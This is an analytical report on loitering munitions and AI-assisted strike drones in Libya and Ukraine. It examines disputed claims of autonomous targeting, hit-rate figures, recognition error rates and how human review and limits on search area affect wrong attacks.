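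Bode and Watts argue that automation in loitering munitions already appears to have reduced the quality of human control over particular attacks. Their catalogue shows only that manufacturers have built, or say they have built, functions that would allow less control. Without knowing which functions armies switch on, nobody can tell from it how much control operators have lost. The catalogue is better evidence for their call for more openness from governments.

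### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known dispute over a loitering munition shows how little outsiders can establish after an attack. It concerns the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor Turkish drone that Watts and Bode class as an anti-personnel weapon. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya a year earlier, when forces affiliated with the Libyan government attacked units loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote, in a passage Watts quotes, that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

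The manufacturer, STM, denied it. In a post for the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts quote the company as saying that the operator fully performs the drone's missions. They also found that before the UN report STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and image processing based on deep learning. STM had a commercial reason to advertise autonomy to armies that may want it, and to stress operator control once it faced accusations. Its account of how customers are meant to use the Kargu-2 does not establish how one unit used it in Libya.

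The panel's phrase "programmed to attack" also leaves room for doubt. It describes how somebody had set up the weapon, but does not establish that the software selected a particular person or vehicle on a particular day. Brookings is more cautious still, writing that the drones in the attack "may have included" a Kargu-2 and that it is hard to say definitively whether a machine decided to kill anyone.

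Investigators can identify the model from wreckage, but they cannot tell from the wreckage or the damage whether a person picked the target on a screen or the software found a match, because the same model can fly in either mode. Recordings from the control station or the operator's testimony might show which happened, but the force that carried out the attack controls access to both and has little reason to publish them. Watts concludes that open sources generally cannot verify the operator's part in authorising a strike. He suggests that Britain could follow the United States, which once explained to the CCW expert group how crew and machine share the work in one of its air defence systems. Such briefings would clarify what a weapon is designed to do, but investigators of a disputed attack would still need records of the attack itself.

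### When waiting allows more care

There is a good case that loitering munitions can make attacks on armour safer for civilians. The United States has argued in the treaty talks that autonomy in weapons could reduce civilian harm and help carry out a commander's intent. That argument applies even to loitering munitions with little autonomy. If a tank stops beside an occupied house, an artillery crew must either fire or wait and perhaps lose the target. The operator of a loitering munition can keep watching the tank and strike once it reaches open country. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and a weapon that can wait makes more precautions feasible.

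Bode and Watts do not really dispute this. They want states to keep and strengthen direct human assessment of each target in real time, which a camera and a wave-off function make possible. But they doubt whether such assessment will last. According to Brookings, the main pressure against it is that these weapons are most useful where jamming cuts communications, which prevents an operator from approving an attack.

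Limited flight time also puts pressure on the operator. A reader commenting on Bode and Watts's blog post pointed out that an operator who cannot recover the weapon must find a target before its flight time runs out or waste it, and may be tempted to accept a doubtful target. The Switchblade 600 can fly for about 40 minutes, and an operator who has found no target after 38 may judge the next vehicle less strictly. UVision says that the Hero-120 can return to a recovery area, which would remove much of that temptation.

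Whether a loitering munition is comparable to a shell depends on what it does after the operator loses contact with it. If it continues towards the tank the operator marked, it cannot be recalled, but neither can a shell in flight, and the operator has probably had a better look at the target. If it resumes searching, it may strike a vehicle that no person has seen, and it can do so much later and much farther from the spot the operator chose than a sensor-fuzed munition could.

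## Small attack drones in Ukraine

The most common strike drones in Ukraine are smaller and cheaper than most loitering munitions. Soldiers call them FPV ("first-person view") drones because pilots fly them by watching live video from the drone's camera. Pavlov and Hunder reported for Reuters in November 2025 that Russia and Ukraine were both producing several million drones a year. A Ukrainian specialist interviewed in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) said that a device costing 400 or 1,000 dollars can destroy a tank worth millions.

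The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone controls the attack much as the soldier with the wire-guided missile does. He picks the vehicle, steers until impact and can turn away if a car pulls up beside it. But he does this over a radio link, and each army works hard to break the other's links.

### Why jamming moved work to the drone

The link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back to the pilot, and jamming can cut off either. According to TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way*, many vehicles now carry jammers, so the signal may be worst close to the target. The link can also fail with no jammer nearby when a low-flying drone passes behind trees or slopes. The Hornet, a medium-range drone from Perennial Autonomy, communicates by satellite instead, but its antenna sometimes loses the satellite during steep dives and sharp manoeuvres, according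 to УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider report.

All three problems tend to arise late in the attack. The pilot often loses the video feed in the last seconds, when he most needs it to spot a reason to break off.

One solution to jamming is to connect the drone to its pilot by optical fibre. Russian forces began using such drones in mid-2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Jamming does not affect the fibre, and the pilot can watch the target until impact. The institute notes that the idea is decades old, since wire-guided missiles work the same way. The other solution is software that lets the drone do the last part of the pilot's job itself.

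Jamming alone therefore doesn't force an army to give up human control of the final approach. Armies also want the software because a cable limits a drone's range, and Ukraine in particular wants it because it is short of soldiers. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes removing soldiers from direct combat as the Ukrainian military's central aim. A cable doesn't help with that, because every drone still needs a skilled pilot until the end of its flight.

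### One attack with target lock

In autonomous terminal guidance, the weapon steers itself during the last part of its flight. The most important form in Ukraine is target lock, which keeps a drone following an object the operator has marked, even if the radio link fails.

A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder about a strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said his crew could not possibly have hit it without the additional guidance.

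An attack of this kind begins like any other FPV attack. The pilot sees a vehicle on his screen, identifies it and decides to attack. He then marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software, which corrects the drone's course to follow it. If the video or the commands cut out, the drone continues towards the marked vehicle and strikes it with nobody steering. Of the five steps of an engagement, a person finds, identifies and decides, while the drone completes the strike. Assessing the result usually takes another camera, because the strike destroys the drone's own. TWZ describes a video of an earlier Ukrainian attack on a tank, filmed by a second drone from so far away that the attacking drone is hard to make out.

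It is less certain that the link failed during Mex's attack. Pavlov and Hunder explain that drones like his can finish an attack after losing contact, but do not report that his did. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame states in Salon that the link was disrupted. Either way, a person selected the vehicle, so the attack was semi-autonomous. The software did not make the identification any more certain. If the object that "appeared to be" a tank was something else, the drone would still have followed it.

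The time between an operator marking a target and the drone hitting it matters more than what the weapon is called. CSIS reports that drones can lock on to targets up to two kilometres away, while Salon mentions a module that takes over for the final 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and two kilometres in 72. In 72 seconds, a crew can climb out of a tank or a civilian car can drive into the area.

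Mex also said that the software has a memory of objects such as cars and motorcycles. If the pilot places the mark while the drone is still two or three kilometres from a car, the guidance adjusts to the car. This is convenient when there is one vehicle on an empty road, but if a tank and a lorry are close together, the software could select the one the pilot didn't mean, and he won't find out if the link has failed. The range Mex gave is also well above what other sources report. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat, and a Ukrainian drone manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Different cameras may explain part of the gap. But a mark placed from two kilometres away probably covers only a few pixels, so the pilot may be little better than the software at identifying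 what he has marked.

Some drones advertised as intelligent do less than this. TWZ distinguishes a true lock from an autopilot that holds the last course after the link breaks, and could not tell which the early Ukrainian videos showed. Holding a course may be enough to hit a parked tank, but if the tank drives off, the drone hits whatever is now in its path.

### Hit rates and the number of drones per tank

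CSIS reports that guidance of this kind raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. The report calls this "autonomous navigation". *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, The Decoder's summary of the report, explains that the figures refer to terminal guidance on FPV drones.

If every drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, and one attempt does not affect the next, a crew needs 1/*p* drones on average for each hit.

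| Chance that a drone hits | Average number of drones per hit | Of these, the number that miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The average number of drones needed per target thus falls from between 5 and 10 to about 1.3. This agrees fairly well with another figure in the CSIS report, that crews can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. It agrees less well with the report's statement that guidance makes success "three to four times" more likely, because a rise from 20 to 70 percent is a 3.5-fold improvement, but a rise from 10 to 80 percent is eightfold.

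The figures come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. No controlled trial compared guided and unguided drones against the same vehicles under the same jamming. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in reporting high hit rates, and crews may well save their guided drones for targets they expect to hit. It is also unclear which launches the figures include. If the 70 to 80 percent hit rate covers only drones that got close enough to lock on, and half of all drones never get that close, the rate across all launches is nearer 38 percent, or about 2.7 drones per hit.

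The simple average can mislead in another way, because jamming varies from place to place. Suppose that half of all targets are under heavy jamming, where 5 percent of unguided drones hit, and half are under light jamming, where 25 percent hit. The average hit rate is 15 percent, which works out to 6.7 drones per target. But crews would need 20 drones for each heavily jammed target and 4 for each lightly jammed one, or 12 on average, so a commander who planned with the average hit rate would run out of drones.

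CSIS also found that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target. A strike that meets this standard may not stop a tank, and if the tank is parked against a house, the radius may include the house.

Even with these doubts, the improvement is probably large, and some of it benefits civilians. Without guidance, four to nine drones go astray for each one that hits, and some may come down where people live. Far fewer would go astray at the higher rate. But the supply of drones and skilled pilots would also limit attacks less. A crew that used nine drones and much of a morning to hit one tank can attack several vehicles in that time if each takes only one or two drones, and somebody has to identify every vehicle. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with these functions in between 30 minutes and a day. That may be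 enough time to learn how to place a mark, but it is hardly enough to learn to tell a damaged Russian tank from a damaged Ukrainian one in a poor image.

### Evidence against the higher figures

The Institute for the Study of War collected much less favourable reports in June 2025. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front. His drones had trouble following moving targets, and crews struggled to bring quadcopters close enough to use it. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

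These reports may be out of date. The Decoder, drawing on CSIS, writes that the most widely used Ukrainian guidance system can follow targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. However, the system may not usually perform that well in fog and smoke. The manufacturer also had no obvious commercial reason to criticise his own technology.

Good pilots also gain less from the software than the averages suggest. According to CSIS, part of the improvement comes from making the operator's skill matter less, so a skilled pilot with a clear signal starts from a higher success rate. People may still be better at finding targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. The software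 missed many Russian tanks even though Ukraine had plenty of footage of them to train it on. The CSIS figures are consistent with this because they cover only how often drones reach a vehicle that somebody has already found. If anything, the officer's account supports having people find targets and letting the drone steer to them.

The use of such software is growing quickly from a small base. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Інше ТВ's *Розумна зброя* (2026), citing the defence ministry, reported that Ukrainian units were using more than 70 systems with AI or machine vision by August 2026. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have them. LB.ua's interviewee, citing the state's defence technology platform Brave1, said the use of drones with autonomous functions had risen tenfold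 within six months. The growth shows that units want the technology, but neither source gives a hit rate to indicate how well it works.

### Software that proposes the target

With target lock alone, the pilot has to find the vehicle, but newer software also searches for vehicles. РБК-Україна's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали штучний інтелект AURA AI* describes a module, fitted to a drone made by TAF Industries, that detects possible targets and draws a rectangle around each one. The operator confirms the attack, and the drone then follows the target and strikes it without further help. Two Ukrainian brigades have used the drone. A TAF manager says the module highlights targets the pilot might not have noticed.

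A human still approves each strike. But a pilot who noticed a tank only because the software drew a rectangle around it is relying partly on the software's identification, not just on his own reasons for thinking it is a tank. A record of the attack does not show whether the pilot spotted the tank unaided.

Headlines tend to blur the difference between finding a target and deciding to attack it. A Radio Liberty article by Kuzakov and Мартищенко from autumn 2026 is titled *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"). The quotation that introduces it describes an AI that sees a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it when "you" may not see it at all. The AI finds the target in this description, but it is unclear who decides to attack, and a square on a screen suggests that somebody is looking at the screen.

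Other reports from the same autumn rely on inference. In 24 Канал's *Б'ють на 2000 кілометрів*, for example, the aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap argues that pilots are unlikely to steer the last phase of Ukrainian strikes 2,000 kilometres inside Russia, because Starlink does not work there and a stable link is very hard to maintain. He is probably right, but this does not show that the drones select their own targets. Long-range drones mostly attack places that somebody chose days earlier, such as a refinery, and can fly there without a pilot.

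Removing the confirmation step would turn a drone that proposes targets into one that selects them. As with the HX-2, this would require only a software change.

### The Russian V2U

The V2U is the small drone most likely to work this way already. According to Salon, Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered V2Us found a small Nvidia computer that can run AI software on board. V2Us recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator controlled them. McAuliffe concludes that the V2U is configured to select and attack targets without an operator after launch.

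The Institute for the Study of War had earlier described what appears to be the same drone, without naming it. On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist observed six of them flying together, with wings in different colours so they could recognise one another. They reportedly carried a high-resolution camera and a small Nvidia Jetson computer, and navigated by comparing the terrain below with stored images. The institute reported that the drone detects, classifies and selects targets itself and needs no operator to authorise the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day.

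The analysts examined the drone's hardware and inferred its behaviour from it. The camera and computer are weak evidence that the drone chose its own target, since a drone needs both to find its way without satellite navigation. The missing radio is much stronger evidence, because without one nobody could have approved or stopped the attack after launch. It still does not prove that the software chose among several possible targets. A crew could have loaded the picture and position of a particular building before launch, and the drone would then have attacked a target chosen by a human, much as a cruise missile does.

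A drone without a link can hit a fixed building by navigation alone, but to hit a vehicle that has moved since launch, it has to recognise a vehicle. If Russian crews send V2Us after vehicles, as the reports of automatic classification imply, the software very probably selects which ones to attack.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found a Jetson Orin computer with unencrypted object-recognition code in the wreckage. LB.ua, apparently describing the same strike, identifies the drone as a Molniya and reports that the computer held terrain images and code specifying the types of target the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

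This is better evidence than there is for the V2U, because investigators could read what the software was meant to detect. But the sources disagree on what the software did. According to Katola's headline, the drone chose its own target, and LB.ua's interviewee cites specialists who say it effectively decided to strike by itself. Salon, however, reports that human operators selected the petrol station as the target area and the software picked only the final aim point.

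If the crew meant to hit the station, a human selected a civilian site full of fuel, and the software only chose which part of it to strike. If the crew set the station as a search area and the software looked there for anything on its target list, the software selected the target. "Target area" could mean either. The list of target types fits the second reading better, since a drone that only has to reach a known building does not need such a list, but the crew may have left a general-purpose program running. Code can show what a drone was able to recognise but, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya, only records of the attack could establish what happened. Which reading is correct affects who is responsible for the three deaths.

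LB.ua's interviewee offers a harsher explanation, that the Russians do not care and have trained the software to hit any moving object. He gives no evidence for this, and it fits poorly with code that lists types of target, unless the list is so broad that it amounts to the same thing, as it would if it included "vehicle". A drone looking for vehicles could be useful against a column of armour on a road closed to civilians, but almost everything it recognises at a petrol station will belong to a civilian.

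### Ukrainian strikes without an operator

Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human makes the final choice of target, but the council of the country's weapons makers says only that a person takes the final decision in most combat systems (РБК-Україна, *Рої дронів та "розумна" навігація*).

There are at least two claims about the exceptions. According to Salon, Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. He did not say when this happened, and he said that Ukraine was not mass-producing the drone. A former minister is in a position to know, and the claim is somewhat more believable because it is hard to reconcile with the ministry's policy. But a government at war might want its enemy to hear such a claim, and it came without wreckage, video or a list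 of what the drones hit.

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a drone developer, made the other claim to New Scientist, and Ukrainian media relayed it in June 2026. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the drones flew into a set area near Bakhmut, lost contact with their operators, then searched for targets and attacked them. People later found wrecked equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. Its headline presents this as the first time an AI drone decided by itself to kill. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) says more cautiously that fully autonomous drones may have killed people for the first time.

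The caution is justified because, on this account, nobody watched the drones choose their targets. The developer knew what he had programmed them to do, and somebody later found wrecks and bodies where they had flown, in one of the most heavily shelled parts of the front. Artillery or an ordinary FPV drone could have caused some or all of the damage. Salon adds that, according to some reports, the drones were preprogrammed, so they may not have selected the targets at all. The date is also unclear, because Sizov places the trial about two years earlier and also during the Ukrainian counter-offensive, but the main counter-offensive took place in 2023.

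### Whether full autonomy has begun

CSIS states that autonomy is "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press reached a similar conclusion in 2026 after interviewing more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts. The V2U, the Molniya and Fedorov's drone seem to contradict this, but much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of autonomy.

CSIS uses "autonomy" for the ability to achieve goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. A drone that attacks the first thing resembling a tank falls well short of this, because it cannot cope with much that its makers did not foresee. Euromaidan Press reserves "fully autonomous" for a single weapon that navigates, detects, selects and strikes. LB.ua's interviewee would likewise call a drone fully autonomous once all the parts, from navigation to the decision to attack, are ready.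 The standard definition, which the United States and the ICRC share, requires only that the weapon select its own targets. A weapon can meet that test even if it is unintelligent, unreliable and rare. Some of the munitions that searched for tanks in the Cold War came close to meeting it.

The experts in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describe autonomy differently from the ICRC. One says it is too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons, but then describes a drone that an operator guides to an area and that, after losing contact, searches for a target and identifies it independently. Another passage denies that AI can choose which vehicle to hunt, because it can only find the object that best matches a stored image and fly towards it. The ICRC says an autonomous weapon works in this way, by attacking whatever matches a stored pattern. The experts are using "choose" to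 mean something like human judgement, and in that sense they are right, but the distinction makes little difference to the driver of the vehicle attacked.

People also make the opposite mistake of calling a weapon autonomous merely because nobody is aboard. The Decoder reports that in 2026 Ukraine captured a Russian position using only ground robots and drones. In a comparable operation near Kharkiv in December 2024, people steered the robots by remote control throughout, according to CSIS.

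Some of the disagreement is about facts rather than definitions. Kateryna Stepanenko, a researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing". Her institute had reported in 2025 on a Russian drone that needs no operator to authorise the strike. She may doubt that report, or she may mean that the function does not yet work well enough to matter. A programmer for Ukraine's National Guard leans towards the second view, saying that systems which search, identify, decide and attack without supervision are still extremely difficult to make reliable at scale.

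Both sides have very likely launched small drones meant to select their own targets, and it is fairly likely that some of those drones did so. Such attacks are clearly still a small part of the war. Fifty V2Us a day would be about 18,000 a year, well under 1 percent of the drones the two countries build. A drone developer quoted by Euromaidan Press under the name Walrus says that both sides have the capability but do not yet use it widely, and he expected wider use within 18 months. Brave1's tenfold increase does not confirm his forecast, because "drones with autonomy" may include every drone with a target lock, and a pilot still picked the vehicle for most of those.

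## Recognition errors and limits on area, time and targets

Some drones draw a rectangle around a vehicle and wait for a pilot to approve the attack, and a few attack without approval. In both cases software has labelled the vehicle as a tank, and the label may be wrong. How often such errors lead to wrong attacks depends partly on the software and partly on the search area, search time and types of target that people allow the weapon.

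### How software labels an object as a tank

Most current recognition software learns from images in which people have marked and named the vehicles. A training program adjusts the software's internal numbers until its output agrees with those names. Because nobody writes a rule that a tank has a turret, tracks and a long gun, the software relies on whatever features separated tanks from everything else in the training images, and these may not include the turret.

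*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on radar images, divides target recognition into detection and classification. Detection locates the parts of a large image that may contain a target, and classification assigns each part to a category, such as tank or lorry. The software scores each label and reports only those that reach a threshold its designers choose.

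A lower threshold lets the software find more tanks, including those under trees, but also makes it label more tractors as tanks. No threshold prevents both missed tanks and false labels unless every tank scores higher than every other vehicle. The scores also depend on the images the developers had, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten labels with that score will be right on today's battlefield.

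### Why the label is sometimes wrong

Recognition tends to get worse when a scene differs from the training images. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to changes in surroundings, road layout, vehicle types, lighting, camera angle and resolution. The paper's method of adapting a detector to a new place improved its score by 4 to 23 percent over training on the original place alone. Adaptation can therefore recover some of the loss if somebody has images of the new place before the attack.

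Military vehicles are hard to recognise because developers have relatively few pictures of them, often taken in similar surroundings. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO compared how one program represents pictures of dogs and of military vehicles. The program grouped the dogs clearly by breed, but it did not consistently group pictures of the same class of vehicle from Ukraine. The researchers suspect that it mixes the vehicle with its background. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on snowy roads, the program may be more likely to label a tractor on a snowy road as a tank.

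Partial views also cause errors, and the kind of obstruction matters as well as the amount. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, covered parts of pictures of 18 types of military vehicle with grey shapes. One of the programs they tested named 81 percent of the uncovered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when vertical bars hid about 80 percent of the picture, as tree trunks might, and by 60.2 points, to about 21 percent, when thin streaks of simulated rain hid the same amount. This is probably because bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle intact, such as part of a turret, whereas streaks break up every outline. Real rain rarely hides four-fifths of a picture, so this stress test does not predict accuracy in ordinary rain.

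The same researchers found that additional training on military images raised another program's accuracy on clear images from 55.6 to 88 percent. But the program then lost a larger share of its accuracy in simulated snow than before. Averaged over all levels of snow, its accuracy works out at about 32 percent, compared with 30 percent before the training.

Wrecks and decoys are hard to distinguish from working tanks because they look similar. A burnt-out tank keeps most of its outline. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a US Army exercise in late 2020 in which an algorithm helped soldiers and marines identify an inflatable tank in satellite images. The inflatable was the intended target, but an enemy's decoy could presumably pass for a real tank in the same way. Attacking a wreck or a decoy mostly wastes a munition, but it could also harm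 people sheltering behind it or stripping it for parts.

Some false detections don't involve a vehicle, as when a Russian Lancet-3 turned away from an armoured vehicle and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War also reports that the available footage did not show Lancets going after camouflaged targets. Camouflage mainly causes weapons to fail to detect tanks, which is a problem for the attacker, whereas false detections can endanger everyone else in the area.

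Recognition programs may mistake tractors and lorries for armoured vehicles mainly at a distance, when a vehicle is only a few pixels across and its distinguishing details disappear. A tracked excavator with its arm extended can then look like a tank, since it has a body, tracks and something long sticking out at the front. The choice of labels can make this worse, because a program with only military labels has no correct one for an excavator. The best it can do is give every label a low score.

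### What a correct label leaves out

Because the label "tank" covers neither surrender nor civilians nearby, people can die in an attack without any false detection.

The July 2026 strike at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which a New York Times investigation has described in new detail, killed three civilians even though the software may have recognised its target correctly. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators directed the drone towards that particular station, and software trained to recognise propane containers chose the final target. This suggests that people selected the station and the software selected only the aim point. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit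 a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. If the software did recognise a propane container, the strike would count as a success in a test of its recognition.

Developers could add a second detector that looks for people and breaks off the attack when it finds them. This might well save lives, but the evidence on how well it would work from the air is discouraging. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, found that detectors trained on civilian images did best with people who filled a large part of the picture and worst with small objects filmed from above. A drone has to detect a person while it is still far enough away to turn aside, and at that distance the person looks small. Even a good detector would not find people indoors or recognise a surrender.

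### Published error rates

In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on a T-72 tank, another armoured vehicle, an SUV and a pickup. They used infrared video that the US Army had recorded in a desert by day and night, with each vehicle driving in a circle. They trained the detector on images taken from 1 to 2.5 kilometres away, then tested it at those distances and at 3 kilometres. The table shows the results for the tank and the two civilian vehicles.

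| Label | Labels that were right, 1–2.5 km | Labels that were right, 3 km | Vehicles correctly found, 3 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | 99.6% | 69.9% | 61.8% |
| SUV | 99.6% | 56.2% | 37.3% |
| Pickup | 100% | 27.8% | 43.5% |

At the distances it was trained on, the detector found 99.5 percent of the tanks and its labels were almost never wrong. At 3 kilometres, half a kilometre beyond the farthest trained distance, three in ten "T-72" labels were wrong and it missed nearly four in ten tanks. This drop is better evidence of what can happen when conditions change in a way nobody prepared for than of a limit at 3 kilometres, because an army would train its software at every distance it expected to use. The near-perfect figures also overstate the detector's accuracy, because the test images very probably came from the same one-minute videos as the training images.

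Accuracy varied just as widely on footage from a real war. Alblas and colleagues took 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine. They tested the program that had correctly named 81 percent of van Woerden's uncovered pictures, without training it further. It was right 81 percent of the time on one video, 88 percent on another, and 45 percent on the third, which was low quality. The researchers had already cut the vehicles out of the frames, so the program only had to name them, whereas a drone also has to find them.

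Liezenga and colleagues tested how well eight families of detectors, all trained on civilian images, could find and name objects in 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. None of the footage could have been in the training data. The best detector reached an average precision of about 30 percent. For small objects filmed from the air, none exceeded 10 percent on a stricter version of the measure.

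Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, so it differs from the share of labels that are right. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps sufficiently with the one a person drew. Some detectors scored lower because they left a tank's gun barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter in an attack. The researchers also merged tanks, lorries and cars into a single class, so their results do not show how often a detector mistakes a lorry for a tank. The results do support their conclusion that military recognition still needs military training data.

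These tests measure different things under different conditions, so averaging their results would be meaningless. None of them measures how often the software would label one of the hundreds of civilian vehicles in a district as a tank, which is the figure a commander needs most.

### Estimating the share of wrong detections

Engineers call the share of detections that are wrong the false discovery rate. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), which is about spotting drones, defines it as the number of false detections divided by all detections. A planner can estimate it before an attack from four numbers:

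- *T*, the number of tanks in the search area
- *N*, the number of other vehicles there
- *d*, the chance that the software recognises a tank
- *f*, the chance that it mistakes another vehicle for a tank

On average the software then makes *N* × *f* false detections and *T* × *d* correct ones, so the share that is wrong is:

*N f* / (*N f* + *T d*)

Suppose, as an invented example, that an area contains 5 tanks and 200 other vehicles, and that the software recognises 90 percent of the tanks and mistakes 2 percent of the other vehicles for tanks. On average, it would make 4.5 correct detections (5 × 0.9) and 4 false ones (200 × 0.02), so about 47 percent of its detections would be wrong.

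The software correctly classifies about 98 percent of vehicles that are not tanks, but there are forty times as many of these as there are tanks, so it produces nearly as many false detections as correct ones. Doctors have the same problem when they screen a mostly healthy population for a rare disease.

Suppose scouts establish that all five tanks are in one quarter of the area, and that quarter contains only 50 other vehicles. The software makes one false detection there, and the share of detections that are wrong falls to 18 percent. If the weapon keeps searching for two hours and 80 more vehicles drive in, the share rises to 37 percent.

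| Situation | False detections | Correct detections | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, 200 other vehicles | 4 | 4.5 | 47% |
| Quarter of the area, 50 other vehicles | 1 | 4.5 | 18% |
| The same quarter after 80 more drive in | 2.6 | 4.5 | 37% |

The improvement from 47 to 18 percent comes from knowing where the tanks are. A smaller box drawn at random would contain about a quarter of the tanks and a quarter of the other vehicles. The number of false detections would fall from four to one, which matters to the people living there, but 47 percent of detections would still be false, so the weapon would be no more likely to hit a tank when it attacked. If the box contained no tanks, every detection would be false.

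Better software would also help, but it would have to be much better. To bring the share of wrong detections below 5 percent in the whole area, with *d* unchanged, the software could mistake no more than about one vehicle in 840 for a tank. Safdar and colleagues used two civilian vehicles in their test, but testers would have to show the software about 2,500 different ones, in conditions like those of the attack and without a mistake, to be 95 percent confident that it met this limit.

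The formula also shows why a good test result may not carry over to the field: the proportion of tanks to other vehicles affects the share of wrong labels as much as the detector does. Safdar and colleagues' test apparently used three images of other vehicles for each image of a tank. If every false "T-72" label fell on one of those vehicles, the detector mistook roughly 0.13 percent of them for tanks at the trained distances and 9 percent at 3 kilometres. With 5 tanks and 200 other vehicles, about 5 percent of its "tank" labels would be wrong at the trained distances, compared with 0.4 percent in the test. At 3 kilometres, about 85 percent would be wrong, compared with 30 percent in the test. These figures are rough, and some of the false labels may have fallen on the other armoured vehicle in the test, which could also be a lawful target in a war.

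### Adding a human check

Suppose a person now reviews every detection in the whole area before the weapon attacks. If a careful reviewer rejects 90 percent of the false detections and passes 95 percent of the correct ones, 0.4 false detections and about 4.3 correct ones remain, so 9 percent of the attacks would be wrong instead of 47 percent. If a reviewer rejects only 30 percent of the false detections and passes 99 percent of the correct ones, 2.8 false detections and about 4.5 correct ones remain, and 39 percent of the attacks would still be wrong.

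Both attacks formally had a human in the loop. The second reviewer lets through seven times as many errors but also approves slightly more attacks on real tanks, so a unit that judged its reviewers by tanks destroyed would prefer that reviewer. People who are tired, hurried or used to trusting the machine can easily start reviewing as the second reviewer does.

Searching only the quarter of the area with the tanks, without human review, reduces the share of wrong attacks to 18 percent, which is lower than with the inattentive reviewer over the whole area. Adding review to the smaller search reduces the share to about 2 percent with the careful reviewer and 14 percent with the inattentive one. A planner who doubts that the reviewers will have enough time or a clear picture should therefore shrink the area before relying on them.

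### When errors are not independent

The example makes two doubtful assumptions: that a mistake about one vehicle doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely, and that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's.

Fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar crop in the fields can affect the recognition of every vehicle at once. Suppose the software makes no false detections on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth it mistakes 20 percent of other vehicles for tanks. Its average error rate is still 2 percent, and 47 percent of its detections over the ten days are wrong. But all 40 false detections happen on one day, when 90 percent of its detections are wrong. A commander could not predict that day's errors from the other nine days. Similarly, if the software mistakes one model of tractor for a tank, it will probably do so with every tractor of that model in the district.

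Errors shared by the software and the reviewer are worse, because they also raise the average. Both may see the same blurred image, and the lorries that look most like tanks to the software may well look like tanks to a person. Suppose the careful reviewer still rejects 90 percent of ordinary false detections but only 30 percent of these lookalikes, and that half of the false detections are lookalikes. Then 27 percent of the approved attacks would be wrong, instead of 9 percent. A second look from another angle or with another sensor would help more than a second person looking at the same image.

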